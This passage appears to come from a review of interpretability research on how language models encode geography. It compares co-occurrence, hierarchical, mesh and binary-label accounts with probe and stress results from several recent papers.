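Karkada and colleagues tested geography on the 48 contiguous American states, each reduced to a single central point, although the paper's abstract mentions cities. They calculated the components that the theory predicts if the association between two states fades exponentially with distance, with a length scale σ of 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres). They compared these with the components found in word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, in a text embedding model, and in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B. In all three, the leading components vary gradually across the country, much as the theory predicts.

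This is good evidence that states have a spatial arrangement, since the researchers extracted the components without using coordinates. But it can't show whether a model encodes where places are within a state, because each state is a single point. The comparison is also loose, because the researchers chose σ by eye, judged the match from maps, and left out Gemma's first component, which mainly reflected how many word fragments a state's name has. The similarities between states also contained signals other than geography.

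They also didn't measure how often states at different distances from each other appear together in text. They checked the assumption directly only for months and years, where it held well. For places, the evidence for it is that the resulting geometry looks right.

### Why deleting sentences does not destroy the geometry

If the geometry depended on places being mentioned together, it should be fragile, because most pairs of small towns rarely appear in the same sentence. Karkada and colleagues tested this with the twelve months, whose vectors normally form a circle. They erased the information about which months appear together by setting Mᵢⱼ to 0 for every pair of months, then recalculated the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

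The order of the months can still be recovered from their associations with thousands of seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Ten such words were enough to reconstruct the circle of months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The explanation is that a hidden variable, the time of year, affects many words at once. The more words this variable affects, the stronger the resulting pattern. Erasing the months' associations with each other changes only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table for a 25,000-word vocabulary, too few to disturb the leading components.

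Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same argument applies to geography. Barenholtz found some support for this in static word embeddings, where many single words have a similarity to place names that correlates with latitude or longitude, at up to 0.45. Words such as "vineyard" or "fjord" could therefore give a town a position even if its name never appears next to those of neighbouring towns. But the hidden variable could also be the country. Words such as "baguette" and "prefecture" would bring French towns together without indicating where in France they are.

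### Borders and shared languages

The assumption that only distance matters is doubtful for places. Newspapers, laws and football leagues are mostly national, so text probably mentions Lyon with Marseille more often than with Turin, although Turin is closer. A shared language could have a similar effect, as with Portugal and Brazil. Karkada and colleagues expect the assumption to hold only when no other feature strongly distinguishes the words. They found a mild exception with calendar years, which form a curve with kinks at the dates of the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles on them. Their test on states avoids the problem because the states are in one country and mostly share a language.

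A border need not destroy position, however. Suppose that being in the same country adds a constant b to the association between two places:

Mᵢⱼ = C(d) + b if i and j are in the same country, and C(d) otherwise

The squared distance between two places' vectors is then still 2C(0) − 2C(d) if they are in the same country, and 2b larger if they are in different countries. The extra term moves countries apart without changing how places are arranged within each one.

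The geometry that text produces depends on which places it associates with each other. If the association between two places depends only on whether they share a country, text produces unordered country labels. If the association also depends on which two countries the places are in, and is stronger for neighbouring countries, text produces regions arranged relative to each other. Text produces positions within a region only if nearby towns, such as two in France, appear together or share associated words more often than distant ones in the same region. Researchers could measure this by counting how often pairs of towns appear together and separating the effects of distance, country and language.

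Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear when words also have yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, that are independent of the hidden variable. A place's country depends on its location, so that proof doesn't cover country.

### When similarity follows a tree

A related theory covers the case where categories matter and distance doesn't. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) assume that how often two words appear together depends on the number of steps between them in a tree of categories. They prove that the leading components then separate the broadest branches, and later ones make finer divisions. In their example, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word embeddings and in the vectors that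 a Gemma model uses to choose its next word.

They tested categories of things rather than places, but continents, countries and states also form a tree. A small example shows how the two theories differ. Four towns lie evenly spaced on a line, two in country A and two in country B. In one case, similarity halves with each step along the line (1, ½, ¼, ⅛). In the other, it is ½ for towns in the same country and ¼ for towns in different countries. The table gives each town's value on the first principal component, scaled so that the largest is 1.

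| Town | Similarity depends on distance | Similarity depends on country |
|---|---|---|
| A, west | −1 | −1 |
| A, east | −0.5 | −1 |
| B, west | 0.5 | 1 |
| B, east | 1 | 1 |

Both versions separate the countries, but only the first orders the towns within each country. Both theories also predict that broad divisions come first, so a leading component that separates the eastern United States from the west is weak evidence for either. The theories differ in their predictions near a boundary, where values should rise gradually if distance matters and jump if only the category does.

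### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place is represented as a combination of nearby reference points. This is a middle position between labels and coordinates.

Suppose that a line has reference points at 0 and 100 kilometres, with the vectors u and v. A town at 30 kilometres would have the representation:

0.7u + 0.3v

A probe that assigns 0 to reference point u and 100 to reference point v outputs 30, the town's exact position. A label would record only that the town is nearest to u. The reference points are discrete, like labels, but their weights vary by degree, so the mesh also encodes positions between them.

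The vectors u and v can be orthogonal, so the reference points themselves need no spatial arrangement. The mesh could then reconcile two results that seem to conflict. A probe would fail on a left-out continent because its training data lacked most of that continent's reference points, yet the model would still encode position within countries.

Gurnee and Tegmark expected larger models to add more reference points and finer scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities. They offered the mesh as an idea for later work and suggested looking for it with sparse autoencoders, which De Sabbata and colleagues later used to find a feature for southern Italy. Such a feature would support the mesh only if its strength faded gradually with distance from a centre, because a feature that is either on or off across a region only labels that region.

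### Sixteen halvings

Labels can also approach coordinates without any graded weights, provided that there are enough levels. Take a line of 40,000 kilometres, about the length of the equator, and label each place by whether it is in the western or eastern half. Then halve each half, and so on. After sixteen halvings, each cell is 40,000 / 2¹⁶ kilometres long, or about 0.6. If every label b is 0 or 1, a linear probe can read the position directly:

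x = 20,000b₁ + 10,000b₂ + 5,000b₃ + … + 0.6b₁₆

The table shows how quickly R² rises for places spread evenly along the line, with the probe guessing the middle of each cell.

| Halvings | Length of a cell | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 km | 0.750 |
| 2 | 10,000 km | 0.938 |
| 3 | 5,000 km | 0.984 |
| 4 | 2,500 km | 0.996 |
| 8 | 156 km | above 0.9999 |
| 16 | 0.6 km | above 0.9999 |

Two halvings already give a score above the 0.911 that Llama-2-70B reached on the world map. Real administrative divisions get smaller almost as quickly. France has about 35,000 communes, averaging about 4 kilometres across, so a model with labels for continent, country, region, department and commune could place a French address within a few kilometres.

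But these labels don't make the activations resemble a map. Two neighbouring places on either side of the line's midpoint differ in all sixteen labels, while two places exactly 20,000 kilometres apart can differ in only the first. If every label has an equally strong direction, the neighbours' activations will be four times as far apart as those of the distant pair. A probe would not reveal this, so researchers also need to examine the distances between activations.

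### Scoring rival shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare such geometries. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a shape and write down how far apart every pair of items should be on it.
2. The method places the items in a few dimensions so that they have those distances, then fits a linear map W from the activations to these positions.
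3. It scores the map on items left out of the fitting, using a measure called stress:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Here xᵢ is the activation for item i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance the shape requires between items i and j. Lower stress S means a better fit, and the paper reports −log S, so higher scores are better. One of the shapes expresses the unordered-labels reading as a set of clusters, with a distance of 0 between items that share a label and 1 between all others.

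Most of the paper is about time. When a prompt gave three people's dates and asked who did something first, a circle usually fitted the activations best, but clusters fitted best when the prompt gave similar dates and asked who did it in a particular season. The geometry of places may also depend on the question. A model might cluster towns when asked about their country but arrange them smoothly when asked about distance.

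The geography experiment used 2,000 prompts that stated where three people live, such as Boston, Toronto and Cancún, and asked who lives closest to the first person. Tiblias and colleagues compared four shapes: a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with straight-line distances through its interior, and a geometry based on distances along the Earth's surface.

| Model | Flat map | Cylinder | Surface distance | Sphere |
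|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.931 | 2.071 | 2.118 | 2.285 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.768 | 1.906 | 1.975 | 2.135 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.947 | 2.070 | 2.073 | 2.248 |

The sphere fitted best for all three models, and the flat map fitted worst. But all four shapes use each city's exact coordinates, and the comparison didn't include clusters. Country labels alone could also produce the sphere, as with the globe decoded from Llama-3. The models answered only 49% to 55% of the questions correctly, about what they would get by picking one of the other two people at random, so they don't seem to have made much use of this geometry.

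Placing every city at its country's centroid on the sphere would be a fairer comparison than adding clusters. In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance apart, so clusters for 150 countries would fit badly even if the model had perfect country labels, whereas the centroids need no extra dimensions. Researchers should then calculate stress only for pairs of cities in the same country, because pairs in different countries would otherwise dominate the score, as they dominate R².

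### A world without country names

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on data that contained no country names or coordinates. The models saw only random identifiers for 5,075 real cities, such as "c_0865", and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question about them: the distance or compass direction between two cities, the angle or area formed by three, the perimeter of a shape, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines cross.

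Linear probes recovered the coordinates with an R² close to 1 from models trained on any one of these tasks, except for crossing lines, which a model could not learn alone. But the geometry differed by task. Training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, distances produced thread-like structures, and compass directions produced separate regional clusters. The activations in these clusters still contained almost exact positions, so clustering alone does not show that a model encodes only regions. A model trained on all seven tasks had a world map in its leading principal components, so the map was visible without a probe.

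Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. In a version of the left-out-region test, a probe trained only on real cities had to locate the invented ones. The probe did fairly well when the extra training used angles and compass directions, but failed when the training used distances and perimeters. Among pairs of tasks, errors were nearly ten times as large for pairs that included distance. When Atlantis was part of the original training, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others.

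A transformer can therefore learn a coordinate system that extends to a region the probe has never seen. Llama-2-7B did not appear to have one that extended to whole unseen continents, but Atlantis is an easier case because it lies between continents the probe was trained on.

The training data is also very different from ordinary text. Almost every question depends on exact positions, with a million examples per task, and there are no countries for the model to use as a shortcut. Park shows that a model can learn position without region labels, but not whether it would do so when labels are available and predict most of the text almost as well. Assigning each city to a country and adding questions about countries would test this. If the model still encoded exact positions when most questions needed only the country, that would show that labels alone don't prevent it from learning position.
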